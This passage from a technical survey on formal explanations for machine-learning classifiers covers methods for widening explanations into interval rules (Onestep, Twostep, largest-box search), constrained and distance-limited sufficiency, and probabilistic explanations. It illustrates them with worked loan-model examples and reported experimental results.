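A range therefore always ends before the first value that could change the prediction. If a model treats ages 30 to 40 differently from all others, the range for a 25-year-old must stop before 30, even though an age of 45 would not change the prediction. The formal definition in the 2024 paper allows any set of values and would include the ages above 40, but the algorithm for numerical features returns a single interval.

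The step size limits the precision. One example in the paper is a model that grades students from four marks between 0 and 10: quiz $Q$, exam $X$, homework $H$ and an optional project $R$. The final score is the larger of $0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H$ and $R$. A score of 9 or more earns an A, and a score from 7 up to 9 earns a B. A student with marks $(5, 10, 5, 8)$ gets a B, and $\{Q, R\}$ is a sufficient feature set. With $\delta = 0.2$, widening gives

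$$Q \in [0, 6.6] \;\wedge\; R \in [7, 8.8] \;\rightarrow\; \text{grade B}.$$

The exact limits are higher. With full marks for exam and homework, the student gets an A only from $Q = 6.67$ upwards, and the project alone earns an A only from $R = 9$ upwards. The method stops at most one step short of each limit.

Smaller steps lose less of the possible range but need more tests. For a distance of 10 and a precision of 0.01, moving step by step can take 1,000 tests. Binary search needs about ten, and Izza and colleagues suggest it for features with finite domains. Binary search works because if a range passes the test, any smaller range inside it also passes.

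For tree ensembles, the algorithm needs no step size because it can find the exact limit by moving a bound from one threshold to the next.

The 2024 paper tested this version on random forests of 100 trees and reports results for 34 datasets with 4 to 60 features. For half of the datasets, the average time per instance was at most 0.53 seconds. The overall average, 7.72 seconds, is much higher mainly because one dataset, *wpbc*, averaged 144 seconds.

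On *recidivism*, the widened rules covered about 5 times as much of the input space as the original ones, and on *texture* $5 \times 10^{38}$ times as much. The average rule for *texture* has about 23 features, so making each range 50 times as wide would be enough to produce such a factor. The original *texture* rules covered so little of the space that the widened ones may still cover very little.

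Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, tried widening on a neural network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical features. They wrote their own version for the Marabou verifier, a solver for neural networks, with a strict limit on the number of attempts to move a bound:

| | Features no longer fixed to one value | Solver calls | Time (s) |
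|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient feature set | 38% | 13 | 0.08 |
| After widening | 79% | 40.4 | 0.53 |

Widening tripled the number of calls and replaced the exact values of about two thirds of the features that the deletion algorithm had kept with intervals. The other third stayed at the patient's exact values. The limit on attempts may explain some of these, but Labbaf and colleagues point out that the order of the features can have the same effect, because widening early features can leave too little room to widen later ones.

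### Jumping to the nearest counterexample

Instead of approaching a bound step by step, an optimiser can compute where it has to stop. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* calls this method Onestep. To find the upper bound for feature $i$, it solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\min\; & x_i \\
\text{subject to}\; & v_i \le x_i \le \text{the top of its domain},\\
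& \text{ranges already found for earlier features},\\
& x_j = v_j \text{ for later features in } X,\\
& \text{the encoding, and a prediction other than } c.
\end{aligned}$$

Features outside $X$ remain free. The solution is the nearest value above $v_i$ at which the prediction can change, so the values between them are safe. Onestep sets the upper bound a tiny $\varepsilon$ below this value, or at $v_i$ if subtracting $\varepsilon$ would give a value below $v_i$. If the problem has no solution, no higher value can change the prediction, and Onestep moves the bound to the top of the domain. It finds the lower bound the same way, with a maximum instead of a minimum.

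For the loan applicant, Onestep first finds the highest income, up to 8, at which an applicant with a debt of 3 can be rejected. With employment free, rejection is possible at any income below 5, so the lower bound is 5 to within $\varepsilon$. The optimisation for the upper bound has no solution, so that bound is 10. Two more optimisations give a debt range of $[0, 3]$. Small steps would find the same 15% box, but Onestep needs only four optimisations, two per feature, and its result does not depend on a step size.

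Each of these problems is a linear program for a linear classifier and a MILP for a ReLU network. The optimisation makes individual ranges exact, but they still depend on the order in which the features are widened.

### Leaving room for later features

Twostep, the other method in the same paper, holds back some of the early ranges so that later features have room to grow. A parameter $p$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of each range to keep for the time being. With $p = 0.5$ and income first, it proceeds as follows:

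1. Find the income range with debt fixed at 3, which is $[5, 10]$.
2. Move each bound halfway back towards the applicant's income of 8, which gives $[6.5, 9]$.
3. Find the debt range for incomes in $[6.5, 9]$, which is $[0, 4.5]$, and shrink it towards 3 in the same way, to $[1.5, 3.75]$.
4. Start a second pass and widen income as far as possible for debts in $[1.5, 3.75]$. The result is $[5.75, 10]$.
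5. Widen debt as far as possible for incomes in $[5.75, 10]$. The result is $[0, 3.75]$.

The final box covers $4.25 \times 3.75 = 15.9\%$ of the space, compared with 15% for Onestep. This calculation follows the algorithm's listing, in which the first pass holds earlier features at their shrunken ranges. The formula that the listing refers to uses the full ranges instead. If the formula were applied as written, debt's range could not extend above 3, and Twostep would return the same box as Onestep.

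Twostep's result still depends on the order, but less than Onestep's. If debt comes first, Twostep returns $[7.25, 10]$ for income and $[0, 5.25]$ for debt, with a coverage of 14.4% instead of Onestep's 12%. Changing $p$ cannot produce the best box either. With income first, the upper bound on debt is $3 + 3p(1 - p)$, which is at most 3.75, but the best box needs 4.

Twostep can also cover less than Onestep. For an applicant with income 8 and debt 4, Onestep with income first happens to find the best box, $[6, 10]$ and $[0, 4]$, which covers 16%. Twostep with $p = 0.5$ widens income less and ends with $[6.5, 10]$ and $[0, 4.5]$, which covers 15.75%.

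An example from the paper shows the intended effect on real data. A linear support vector machine classifies an iris flower as *setosa*, and the two methods explain why:

| | Onestep | Twostep |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal width | 2.51 to 4.40 | 2.84 to 4.40 |
| Petal length | 1.00 to 1.40 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Petal width | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.38 |
| Flowers covered, out of 150 | 8 | 13 |

After widening sepal width, Onestep could not raise the upper bounds on petal length and petal width above the flower's own values of 1.4 and 0.3. Twostep widens sepal width slightly less and gets wider intervals for both petal measurements.

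#### How much Twostep gains

The experiments compared the methods on 12 datasets with 4 to 34 features, using linear support vector machines and neural networks with one hidden layer. Each model trained on 25% of the data, and the rest supplied the instances to explain. Coverage is the average number of instances in the dataset that meet a rule, including the instance being explained. Five of the datasets show the pattern for neural networks with $p = 0.25$:

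| Dataset (features, instances) | Onestep, coverage | Twostep, coverage | Onestep, time (s) | Twostep, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion (4, 748) | 149.55 | 157.78 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Banknote (4, 1,372) | 25.15 | 33.34 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Glass (9, 214) | 1.46 | 2.52 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Wine (13, 178) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Ionosphere (34, 351) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.94 | 4.02 |

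The headline result of *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* is up to 72.60% more coverage for 55.65% more time. Both figures are averages over the instances of a single dataset, Glass. Averaging the percentages across all 12 datasets gives about 13.5% more coverage for 49% more time with neural networks, and about 8% more coverage for 37% more time with support vector machines. The largest increase in time was 156%, on Ionosphere with $p = 0.75$.

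On the datasets with 13 or more features, both methods produced rules for neural networks that covered barely more than one instance on average, so nearly every rule applied only to the instance it was meant to explain. The paper lists this loss of coverage in higher dimensions as a limitation of both methods.

A rule can cover more space without covering more real instances, so the experiments also tested each rule on 100 artificial instances close to the original one. By this measure, Twostep with neural networks did better than Onestep for 136 instances of the Breast Cancer dataset, compared with two when counting real data. But the artificial instances for this dataset differed from the original by at most 0.001 per feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the improvement is very local.

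For support vector machines on the User Knowledge Modeling dataset, Twostep covered more instances than Onestep in 60 cases, fewer in 89 and the same number in 154. For neural networks on the Glass dataset, Twostep covered more in 66 cases and fewer in two.

The average width of the ranges hardly changed on most datasets, and on User Knowledge Modeling with neural networks it fell slightly while coverage rose. Coverage can rise without the average width increasing, as in the income and debt example, where every box has a total width of 8 but coverage varies from 12% to 16%.

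The experiments did not include the older method with fixed steps. The paper treats Onestep as an improved version of that method, so that beating Onestep implies beating fixed steps. This is reasonable for individual ranges, since a fixed step can only stop short of the exact limit, but it does not follow for the whole box, because stopping short on one feature can leave room to widen the next.

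For example, suppose an applicant to the linear loan model $f = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 4$ has income 6 and debt 3. If Onestep widens income first, it lowers the income bound to 3.5 and leaves debt at no more than 3, for a coverage of 19.5%. Fixed steps of 0.7, also starting with income, stop at an income of 3.9. This leaves room to raise the debt bound to 3.7, and the box covers 22.6%. A coarse step can thus have the same effect as Twostep by accident. These experiments do not measure how often this happens in practice or how much time Onestep saves over fixed steps.

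### Searching for the largest box

All the methods so far widen one feature at a time and can miss the largest box. Izza and colleagues find it for tree ensembles by working in the opposite direction. They start with a box that is too large and let counterexamples cut it down:

1. Propose the largest box that contains the instance and avoids every counterexample found so far.
2. Ask the solver whether the box contains an input with a different prediction.
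3. If it does, add a clause that excludes this counterexample from all later proposals, and go back to step 1.
4. If it does not, return the box.

The method needs a finite list of possible bounds, which the thresholds of the trees provide. To try it on the loan network, let the bounds be whole numbers and restrict only income and debt. The counterexamples in this run all have no years of employment:

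| Proposed income | Proposed debt | Coverage | Counterexample (income, debt) | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[0, 10]$ | $[0, 10]$ | 100% | $(4.9, 3)$ | $l_1 \ge 5$ |
| $[5, 10]$ | $[0, 10]$ | 50% | $(8, 6.1)$ | $u_2 \le 6$ |
| $[5, 10]$ | $[0, 6]$ | 30% | $(6.5, 4.6)$ | $l_1 \ge 7 \vee u_2 \le 4$ |
| $[5, 10]$ | $[0, 4]$ | 20% | $(5.5, 3.6)$ | $l_1 \ge 6 \vee u_2 \le 3$ |
| $[7, 10]$ | $[0, 6]$ | 18% | $(7.5, 5.6)$ | $l_1 \ge 8 \vee u_2 \le 5$ |
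| $[6, 10]$ | $[0, 4]$ | 16% | none | |

The last box is the largest correct one because every correct box satisfies all the clauses, and each proposal is the largest box that satisfies them. The same reasoning applied to the smallest sufficient set in the previous section.

The search can start without a chosen set of features, because a feature drops out of the rule if its range remains its whole domain. If employment may also vary in the proposals, the search ends with "employment is at least 8 years" and a coverage of 20%.

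The method proposes a box by maximising the product of the range shares. Because solvers maximise sums, Izza and colleagues weight each range by the logarithm of its share and add the weights. In their example, a forest of three trees classifies a flower with a petal width of 0.2 as *setosa*. The forest tests petal width, whose domain is $[0, 3]$, against 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65. The range must contain 0.2, so it can be $[0, 0.75)$, $[0, 1.55)$, $[0, 1.65)$ or $[0, 3]$. The solver then finds that the same flower with a petal width of 0.8 would be *versicolor*, which rules out all but $[0, 0.75)$.

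The proposals are solutions to an optimisation problem that can be written in several ways. A simple MaxSAT version has one variable for every possible range of a feature, so the number of variables grows with the square of the number of thresholds. Adding variables for the lower and upper bounds makes the clauses that exclude counterexamples much shorter, and the resulting version translates directly into a MILP.

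#### What the largest boxes gain, and what they cost

Izza and colleagues tested the search on 12 numerical datasets, with 25 random instances each and a limit of 15 minutes per instance. For comparison, they also computed ordinary interval rules, whose bounds cannot move but whose coverage need not be the largest. These are some of the results for random forests, with the MILP version making the proposals:

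| Dataset (features) | Ordinary rule, coverage | Largest box, coverage | Ordinary rule, time (s) | Largest box, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris (4) | 9.65% | 9.85% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| banknote (4) | 11.84% | 24.11% | 0.12 | 20.98 |
| bupa (6) | 0.39% | 4.20% | 0.15 | 13.02 |
| appendicitis (7) | 5.30% | 18.44% | 0.16 | 97.23 |
| wine-recog (13) | 1.51% | 3.49% | 0.27 | 196.06 |

Average coverage at least doubled on six of the 12 datasets and hardly changed on some of the others. Coverage for individual instances sometimes grew far more, in one case by a factor of 6,350. For boosted trees, average coverage at least doubled on five datasets, and the slowest dataset took an average of 84 seconds per instance.

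The running time depends partly on the number of proposals, which averaged from about 2 to 141 for the forests. In the worst case, the number of proposals grows exponentially with both the number of features and the number of thresholds. The running time also depends on the solver. The MILP solver finished all 300 forest instances in time, while the simple MaxSAT version failed to finish 68 and the version with bounds failed to finish 34.

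These results are hard to compare with those for Twostep because the models differ, and coverage is measured as a share of the input space for the trees but as a number of data points for the networks. The results still show that widening one feature at a time can lose a large part of the available coverage, even when every individual bound is exact.

#### When the largest box needs an extra feature

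Izza and colleagues require the features in the largest box to form a sufficient feature set. Their search does not guarantee this, because it only checks whether the box is correct. For example, a model might reject everyone with an income below 1, and everyone with an income below 9 who has worked for less than a year. For an applicant with an income of 9.5 and five years of employment, income alone is sufficient for approval. The widest rule that uses only income is "income is at least 9", which covers 10% of the space. The rule "income is at least 1 and employment is at least one year" is also correct and covers 81%, so the search would return it, although employment is unnecessary at the applicant's exact income.

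The larger rule is probably more useful, so relaxing the definition would make more sense than changing the search. The features in such a rule may not form a minimal set for the instance.

The example also contradicts a remark in the 2024 paper. Izza and colleagues suggest that widening could start from the full instance and drop every feature whose range reaches its whole domain, and they say the remaining features form a sufficient feature set. If income is widened first in this example, the procedure keeps both features and returns the 81% rule.

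### Intervals for contrastive sets

Contrastive sets can also have intervals. An ordinary contrastive set lists the features that can change the prediction, but not the values that would do so. The interval version adds a range of new values for each of these features, excluding the instance's own value, and keeps all other features fixed at the instance's values.

Izza and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a high risk of disease for people aged 60 or over who weigh at least 80 kg. Ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg. For a person aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, the interval rule is "age 60 to 80 and weight 80 to 150". Changing only the age to a value in $[20, 60)$, or only the weight to a value in $[50, 80)$, changes the prediction.

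The duality between the two kinds of set also holds for these ranges. Every interval rule and every interval contrastive set must share a feature on which their ranges do not overlap, here $[60, 80]$ and $[20, 60)$ for age. If the ranges overlapped on every shared feature, the same input could be both guaranteed to keep the prediction and able to change it. This duality lets the search for the largest box use counterexamples.

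The definition requires only that at least one combination of values in the ranges changes the prediction. The age range $[20, 65)$ meets this condition, even though people aged 60 to 64 would still be at high risk and the range overlaps with the interval rule. Izza and colleagues therefore recommend shrinking the ranges as far as possible. Taken literally, this would leave a single age, such as 20. Their preferred answer, $[20, 60)$, instead meets a stronger condition than the definition's, because it is the widest range in which every value changes the prediction.

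In the 2024 experiments on random forests, interval contrastive sets took less than a second on average for 32 of the 34 datasets, and never more than 2.25 seconds.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a "conjunctive counterfactual", which gives some features new values, keeps others at the instance's values, and guarantees that the prediction changes whatever values the remaining features take. For the loan applicant $(8, 3, 9)$, setting both income and employment to 0 leads to rejection at any level of debt. The new values are exact, so the explanation covers more than one input only if it leaves some features free.

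## Choosing which inputs the rule must hold for

The loan model does not satisfy the rule "if income is between 4 and 10, approve", because it rejects the applicant $(4, 4, 0)$. But suppose debt never exceeds half of income, perhaps because other lenders enforce this limit. Then no one like $(4, 4, 0)$ will apply, and the rule is correct for every possible applicant. Income minus debt is at least half of income, so an income of 4 or more gives $h_1 \ge 2$ and $s \ge 0$.

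Sufficiency, as defined so far, covers every combination of values in the domain, including combinations that never occur. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) argue in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this makes sufficient feature sets longer than necessary. It also makes contrastive sets suspect, since the change they describe may lead to an input that cannot exist. One can narrow the claim by excluding impossible inputs, considering only inputs near the instance, or allowing a certain share of exceptions.

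### Background constraints

Let $B$ be a formula that describes which inputs can occur, here $x_2 \le x_1/2$. It joins the sufficiency test as one more condition:

$$E \text{ is sufficient for } c \text{ given } B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad E \wedge D \wedge B \wedge M \wedge \neg c \ \text{ has no solution.}$$

The deletion algorithm then works as before. For the applicant $(8, 3, 9)$, the constraint changes the sufficient feature sets from $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ to $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$. If the applicants who satisfy the constraint are spread evenly over income and debt, the widened rule for income, $[4, 10]$, covers 84% of them. The best rule on income and debt found without the constraint, with income in $[6, 10]$ and debt in $[0, 4]$, covers 60%.

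In *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2022) derive this test for classifiers with yes/no features by treating the classifier as a partial function, one that is undefined on impossible inputs. The premise then has to entail $B \rightarrow c$, "if the input is possible, it gets class $c$". Requiring $B \wedge c$ instead would mean that the premise also has to prove that the input is possible. For the loan applicant, fixing employment at 9 years does not determine whether debt is below half of income, so $\{x_3\}$ would no longer be sufficient, and only $\{x_1, x_2\}$ would remain.

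Gorji and Rubin show the difference on a decision tree that predicts recovery after a head injury. The tree uses yes/no features such as "age group 1" and "age group 2", and the constraint is that exactly one feature in each such group is true. For one patient, the path through the tree has five conditions:

- Without the constraint, the only sufficient set has four: not age group 6, not age group 7, and one value each for motor response and pupils.
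- With the constraint, there is also a set of three: age group 1 and the same two values.
- Requiring $B \wedge c$ gives a premise that mentions nearly every feature.

The set of three features is less general than the set of four. It covers only patients in age group 1, who are never in group 6 or 7, while the set of four also covers groups 2 to 5. With constraints like this, a premise with fewer features does not always cover more inputs.

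Readers may also learn little about the model from a premise that relies on the constraint. In the loan example, debt alone is sufficient, and widening its interval gives the rule "if debt is at least 2, approve". The rule is correct because, under the constraint, a debt of 2 or more implies an income of 4 or more. A reader who does not know this would conclude that debt raises the score, although more debt can only lower it.

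Gorji and Rubin have a similar case in noughts and crosses, where a decision tree predicts whether player X has won. Given constraints on valid play, one sufficient premise is that the centre, middle right and bottom middle squares are empty and O holds the bottom right. Although this premise doesn't mention X, it implies that X has won if the game is finished, mostly because of the rules of the game. Every line through O's corner passes through an empty square, O has too few other marks to complete a line elsewhere, and an unfilled board rules out a draw.

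Contrastive sets tend to grow under constraints. Without the constraint, the loan applicant had two, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, based on the rejected applicants $(0, 3, 0)$ and $(8, 10, 0)$. Both of those applicants break the constraint, and the only contrastive set that remains is $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$. Yu and colleagues prove that, for an instance that satisfies the constraints, every ordinary sufficient feature set contains one that is minimal under the constraints, and every contrastive set under the constraints contains an ordinary contrastive set.

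#### Learning the constraints from data

There may be no record of which combinations of feature values are possible, so Yu and colleagues extract constraints from the training data. They ignore the class, choose one feature, and treat each of its values as a class to predict from the other features. A MaxSAT solver then lists minimal if-then rules that hold without exception in the data. For example, census records yield the rule "if relationship is 'wife', then status is 'married'". They repeat this for every feature and, in most experiments, keep only rules with at most five conditions.

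They tested the method on 62 versions of 24 public datasets, with numerical features cut into four to six intervals. The models were decision lists, boosted trees and binarised networks. The averages below are for boosted trees and refer to the smallest set for each instance:

| Dataset (features) | Sufficient set, no constraints | Sufficient set, with constraints | Contrastive set, no constraints | Contrastive set, with constraints |
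|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (65) | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| compas (16) | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| lending (35) | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| recidivism (29) | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

Without constraints, changing a single feature was nearly always enough to change the prediction. With constraints, the average number of features that had to change doubled on *adult* and *lending*, which means many of those single-feature changes led to combinations that never appear in the data.

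The constraints add little computing time. In Yu and colleagues' averages, they made sufficient sets faster to compute for decision lists and binarised networks but slightly slower for boosted trees (82 milliseconds, up from 80), although the paper reports a speedup for all three. The constraints also change how other tools perform on the sufficiency test. For boosted trees, the share of Anchors explanations that pass rose from 14% to 73%.

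#### When a learned constraint is false

A false constraint can exclude the only counterexample to a rule. If an applicant like $(4, 4, 0)$ appears despite the constraint, the rule "if income is between 4 and 10, approve" implies approval, but the model rejects the applicant.

On test data, a learned constraint held for about 99% of instances on average, but there were nearly 2,000 constraints per dataset. If each constraint fails on 1% of new instances, a new instance violates about 20 of them on average. This estimate is rough because both numbers vary between datasets, but it suggests that the full set of learned constraints should not be treated as fact.

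Some false constraints do no damage. In an example from the same paper, a decision list predicts a high income for anyone who is married, and otherwise a low income for men who are not husbands. The constraint is that every man with the relationship "not in family" is separated. This is true of the six sample records but false in general, since such a man may never have married. With this constraint, "male and not in family" is sufficient for a prediction of low income. The rule still holds for men who never married, because the list only checks whether someone is married now. The only exception would be a married man recorded as "not in family".

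The instance can also break a constraint, and then the test proves nothing. Suppose the instance is $(4, 4, 0)$ and debt is still assumed to be at most half of income. The premise "income 4 and debt 4" contradicts $B$, so it would pass the test for both rejection and approval, just as a premise outside the domain would. The theorems of Yu and colleagues exclude this case, and software can do the same by first checking the instance against the constraints.

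Yu and colleagues suggest dropping constraints that fail on separate validation data. They also give an algorithm that finds the constraints a particular explanation depends on. It removes one constraint at a time and puts it back only if the proof fails without it. The user can then judge the few that remain.

Those constraints could also go into the premise. The rule "if income is at least 4 and debt is at most half of income, approve" is correct for every input in the domain, without any assumption about who applies. But it is not an interval rule, because one condition links two features.

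### A distance limit around the instance

The next option is to require the rule to hold only for inputs close to the instance. A feature set $X$ is sufficient within distance $\varepsilon$ if every input that agrees with the instance on $X$ and lies at most $\varepsilon$ from the instance receives the same prediction. If the distance is the largest change in any single feature, the limit adds only the linear conditions $v_i - \varepsilon \le x_i \le v_i + \varepsilon$ to the test. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows that the ordinary definition is a special case, and that the duality between sufficient and contrastive sets still holds with the distance limit.

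For the applicant $(8, 3, 9)$, the sufficient feature sets depend on the distance as follows:

| Distance $\varepsilon$ | Sufficient feature sets |
|---|---|
| up to 2 | the empty set |
| above 2, up to 3 | $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$, $\{x_3\}$ |
| above 3 | $\{x_3\}$, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ |

At distance 2, the lowest-scoring applicant is $(6, 5, 7)$, whose score of $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ is just enough for approval. No applicant within that distance is rejected, so no feature has to stay fixed. Beyond distance 3, the limit does not change the sets.

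The minimal premise is the empty set when the model is robust around the instance, meaning that no nearby input gets a different prediction. If there is such an input, called an adversarial example, the features in which it differs from the instance include a contrastive set. Each sufficiency test therefore checks robustness when only the free features can vary, so tools that verify the robustness of neural networks can perform it.

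*VeriX* (2022) applied this approach to image classifiers and to a network that helps aircraft taxi. In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) present its successor, VeriX+, whose batching was described earlier. They argue that allowing unlimited changes to the free features can give explanations too coarse to be useful. For one handwritten digit, VeriX+ kept 137 pixels where VeriX kept 187, and took less than a tenth of the time. For one traffic sign, it kept 117 pixels instead of 276. Over whole datasets, they report explanations that are 38% smaller for traffic signs and take 90% less time to compute for digits.

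*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) adds algorithms for contrastive sets within a distance, including smallest ones, and for listing both kinds of set.

All such sizes depend on the distance $\varepsilon$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ can make a set easier to justify, but never harder, so a set of 137 pixels at one distance may be less informative than a set of 187 at a larger one.

Short premises can also be misleading here, because the features outside $X$ must still stay within $\varepsilon$ of the instance. Written out in full, the empty premise at distance 2 is the interval rule "if income is between 6 and 10, debt between 1 and 5 and employment between 7 and 10 years, approve". This rule has three conditions and covers 4.8% of the input space, while the rule "if employment is between 8 and 10 years, approve" has one condition and covers 20%.

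The distance also treats one unit of income, one unit of debt and one year of employment as equally large, so rescaling a feature can change the result. The distance limit also excludes many possible applicants and can include impossible ones, such as $(6, 5, 7)$, which is close to the instance but has a debt above half of income.

### A probability threshold

The remaining option is to accept some exceptions. A completion of a feature set is an input that keeps the instance's values on that set and has any values elsewhere. The probabilistic version of sufficiency requires only that a random completion gets the same prediction as the instance with probability at least $\delta$:

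$$\Pr_{z}\big[\kappa(z) = \kappa(v) \;\big|\; z_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big] \ge \delta.$$

Such an $X$ is called $\delta$-sufficient, and $\delta = 1$ gives the ordinary definition when the features take finitely many values and every completion has a positive probability. If each free feature of the loan applicant is drawn independently and uniformly from its domain, the probabilities are:

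| Fixed features | Completions approved |
|---|---|
| none | 47% |
| $x_2 = 3$ | 62% |
| $x_1 = 8$ | 70% |
| $x_3 = 9$ | 100% |
| $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 3$ | 100% |

With income fixed at 8, any debt up to 6 leads to approval, which covers 60% of cases. Higher debts are approved only with enough years of employment, which adds another 10 percentage points. The total is 70%, so fixing income alone is enough at $\delta = 0.7$.

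Allowing very few exceptions can make an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a linear classifier with 1,000 yes/no features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the classifier answers "yes" if the weighted sum is at least 1,250. For the instance with every feature at 1, a sufficient feature set must contain at least 251 features, the first and 250 others. But if only the first feature is fixed and fair coin flips set the rest, the expected sum is about 1,500, and the probability that it reaches 1,250 is above 0.999999.

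#### Why deletion fails

The deletion algorithm relies on monotonicity, which probabilistic sufficiency lacks: fixing one more feature can lower the probability. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give a tree over three yes/no features that answers "yes" unless exactly two of them are 1. The instance is $(1, 1, 1)$:

| Number of features fixed at 1 | Completions with the answer "yes" |
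|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 8 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 1 of 1 |

Let $\delta = 5/8$. The empty set passes, so it is the only minimal set. The deletion algorithm starts with all three features. Removing any one of them lowers the probability to 1/2, so the algorithm keeps all three.

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* accepts sets like this one, from which no single feature can be removed. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, for linear models with independent features, every such set is truly minimal.

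For decision trees, finding a minimal set takes polynomial time when $\delta = 1$. But Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal $\delta$-sufficient set for every tree, instance and $\delta$, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof allows $\delta$ to vary with the problem, and they leave open whether the task is also hard for a fixed $\delta$ below 1. Finding a smallest set is hard for every fixed $\delta$.

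They identify two kinds of tree to which these results don't apply. In one, every subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree, so an algorithm can solve the subtrees almost separately and combine the answers to find smallest sets as well as minimal ones. The other kind is monotone trees, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a "yes" into a "no". For these, deleting one feature at a time finds a minimal set, and the required probabilities are easy to compute.

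For other trees, Arenas and colleagues encode the search for a small set as a propositional formula. The formula has one variable per feature, true when the feature stays fixed, and a Boolean circuit that counts the completions that reach leaves with the right class. A SAT solver can then look for a set of at most $k$ features. The worst case remains, but the method worked on practical examples.

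Approximation does not help much either. Subercaseaux and colleagues summarise earlier results showing that, under standard complexity-theory assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set close to the smallest size for neural networks or decision trees.

#### An efficient relaxation for linear models

Linear models have a different difficulty. Computing the exact probability for a given set is as hard as counting the solutions of a propositional formula, and whether a set qualifies may depend on the last digit. But a user who asks for 95% will hardly object to 94.9997%. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore accept a set if it is a smallest one for some threshold $\delta^*$ between $\delta - \varepsilon$ and $\delta + \varepsilon$. Their algorithm has four steps:

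1. Draw $\delta^*$ at random from that range.
2. Score each feature by how much its value supports the prediction. For a "yes", this is the weight if the feature is 1 and minus the weight if it is 0. For a "no", the signs are reversed.
3. Rank the features by score. Some number of features from the top of this ranking always forms a smallest set.
4. Use binary search to find the smallest number that reaches $\delta^*$, estimating each probability from random completions.

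In their example, the weights are $(5, 1, -3, 2, -1)$, the threshold for "yes" is 5 and the instance is $(1, 0, 0, 1, 1)$. The features' scores are $5, -1, 3, 2$ and $-1$. With nothing fixed, 1/4 of the completions get a "yes". Fixing the first feature raises this fraction to 1/2, adding the third raises it to 7/8, and adding the fourth raises it to 1.

Sampling cannot determine whether a probability lies just above or just below the threshold. Drawing the threshold at random makes it unlikely that a probability will be that close to it. With $d$ features and an allowed failure probability of $\gamma$, the running time is proportional to $d/(\varepsilon^2\gamma^2)$, up to logarithmic factors. A bank that needs a probability of at least $\delta$ can set the target to $\delta + \varepsilon/2$ and the tolerance to $\varepsilon/2$, though the algorithm can still fail with probability $\gamma$.

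A polynomial-time method can still be slow. Subercaseaux and colleagues say the computation is already computationally demanding with 500 features, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$. By their formula, each step of the binary search then needs well over a hundred million samples. The method also works only with yes/no features.

#### Which distribution?

The 70% for the loan applicant comes from a uniform distribution, which nothing in the model supports. Other distributions give different percentages for the same premise and model. If debt never exceeds half of income, everyone with an income of 8 has a debt of at most 4, and the model approves 100% of them. If everyone with this income has a debt above 6 and less than six years of employment, the model approves none of them.

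A uniform distribution also gives impossible inputs the same weight as common ones, so a probability threshold alone does not solve the problem that background constraints address. Drawing completions from real data would solve it, but the efficient algorithm for linear models does not cover that case, because its ranking of features requires every free feature to be 1 with the same probability. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether the computation stays tractable when the probabilities differ, even for independent features.

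In their motivating example, a bank tells a rejected customer that 95% of applicants with the same profile would also be rejected. The definition doesn't support that claim. Under the uniform distribution, the 95% refers to random combinations of the other features, and the share among the bank's actual applicants could be anything from 0% to 100%.

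## Rules beyond intervals and beyond a single case

The loan model approves every applicant whose income exceeds their debt by at least 2, whatever their employment. These applicants form a triangle in the plane of income and debt, and the condition $x_1 - x_2 \ge 2$ covers 32% of the input space. The best interval rule on the same two features, with income in $[6, 10]$ and debt in $[0, 4]$, covers 16%.

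Several boxes together cover more, but no finite number of them fills the triangle exactly. On its slanted edge, income exceeds debt by exactly 2. A box that contained two points on this edge, such as $(6, 4)$ and $(7, 5)$, would also contain $(6, 5)$, which the model rejects for an applicant with no years of employment. Each correct box therefore contains at most one of the edge's infinitely many points. The best set of $k$ boxes covers $k/(k+1)$ of the triangle, so it takes nine boxes to cover 90% of a region that one inequality describes completely.

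Kolárik and colleagues make a similar comparison on their three-feature network from the section on encoding, where each feature lies between 0 and 4. For the instance $(1, 1, 3)$, they compare the interval rule "$x_1$ in $[1, 4]$ and $x_3$ in $[3, 4]$", which covers 19% of the space, with the condition $x_1 + x_3 \ge 4$, which covers 50%. Their choice of interval rule makes the contrast look larger than it is, because the lower bound on $x_3$ can drop to 2, which raises the coverage to 37.5%. A wider inequality also exists, since $6x_1 + 5x_3 \ge 16$ is also correct and covers 73%.

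### From a proof to a condition

Labbaf and colleagues call any formula over the features that guarantees a class a "space explanation". Interval rules are a special case, but a space explanation can have any shape and can relate features to each other. To find one, they use Craig interpolation.

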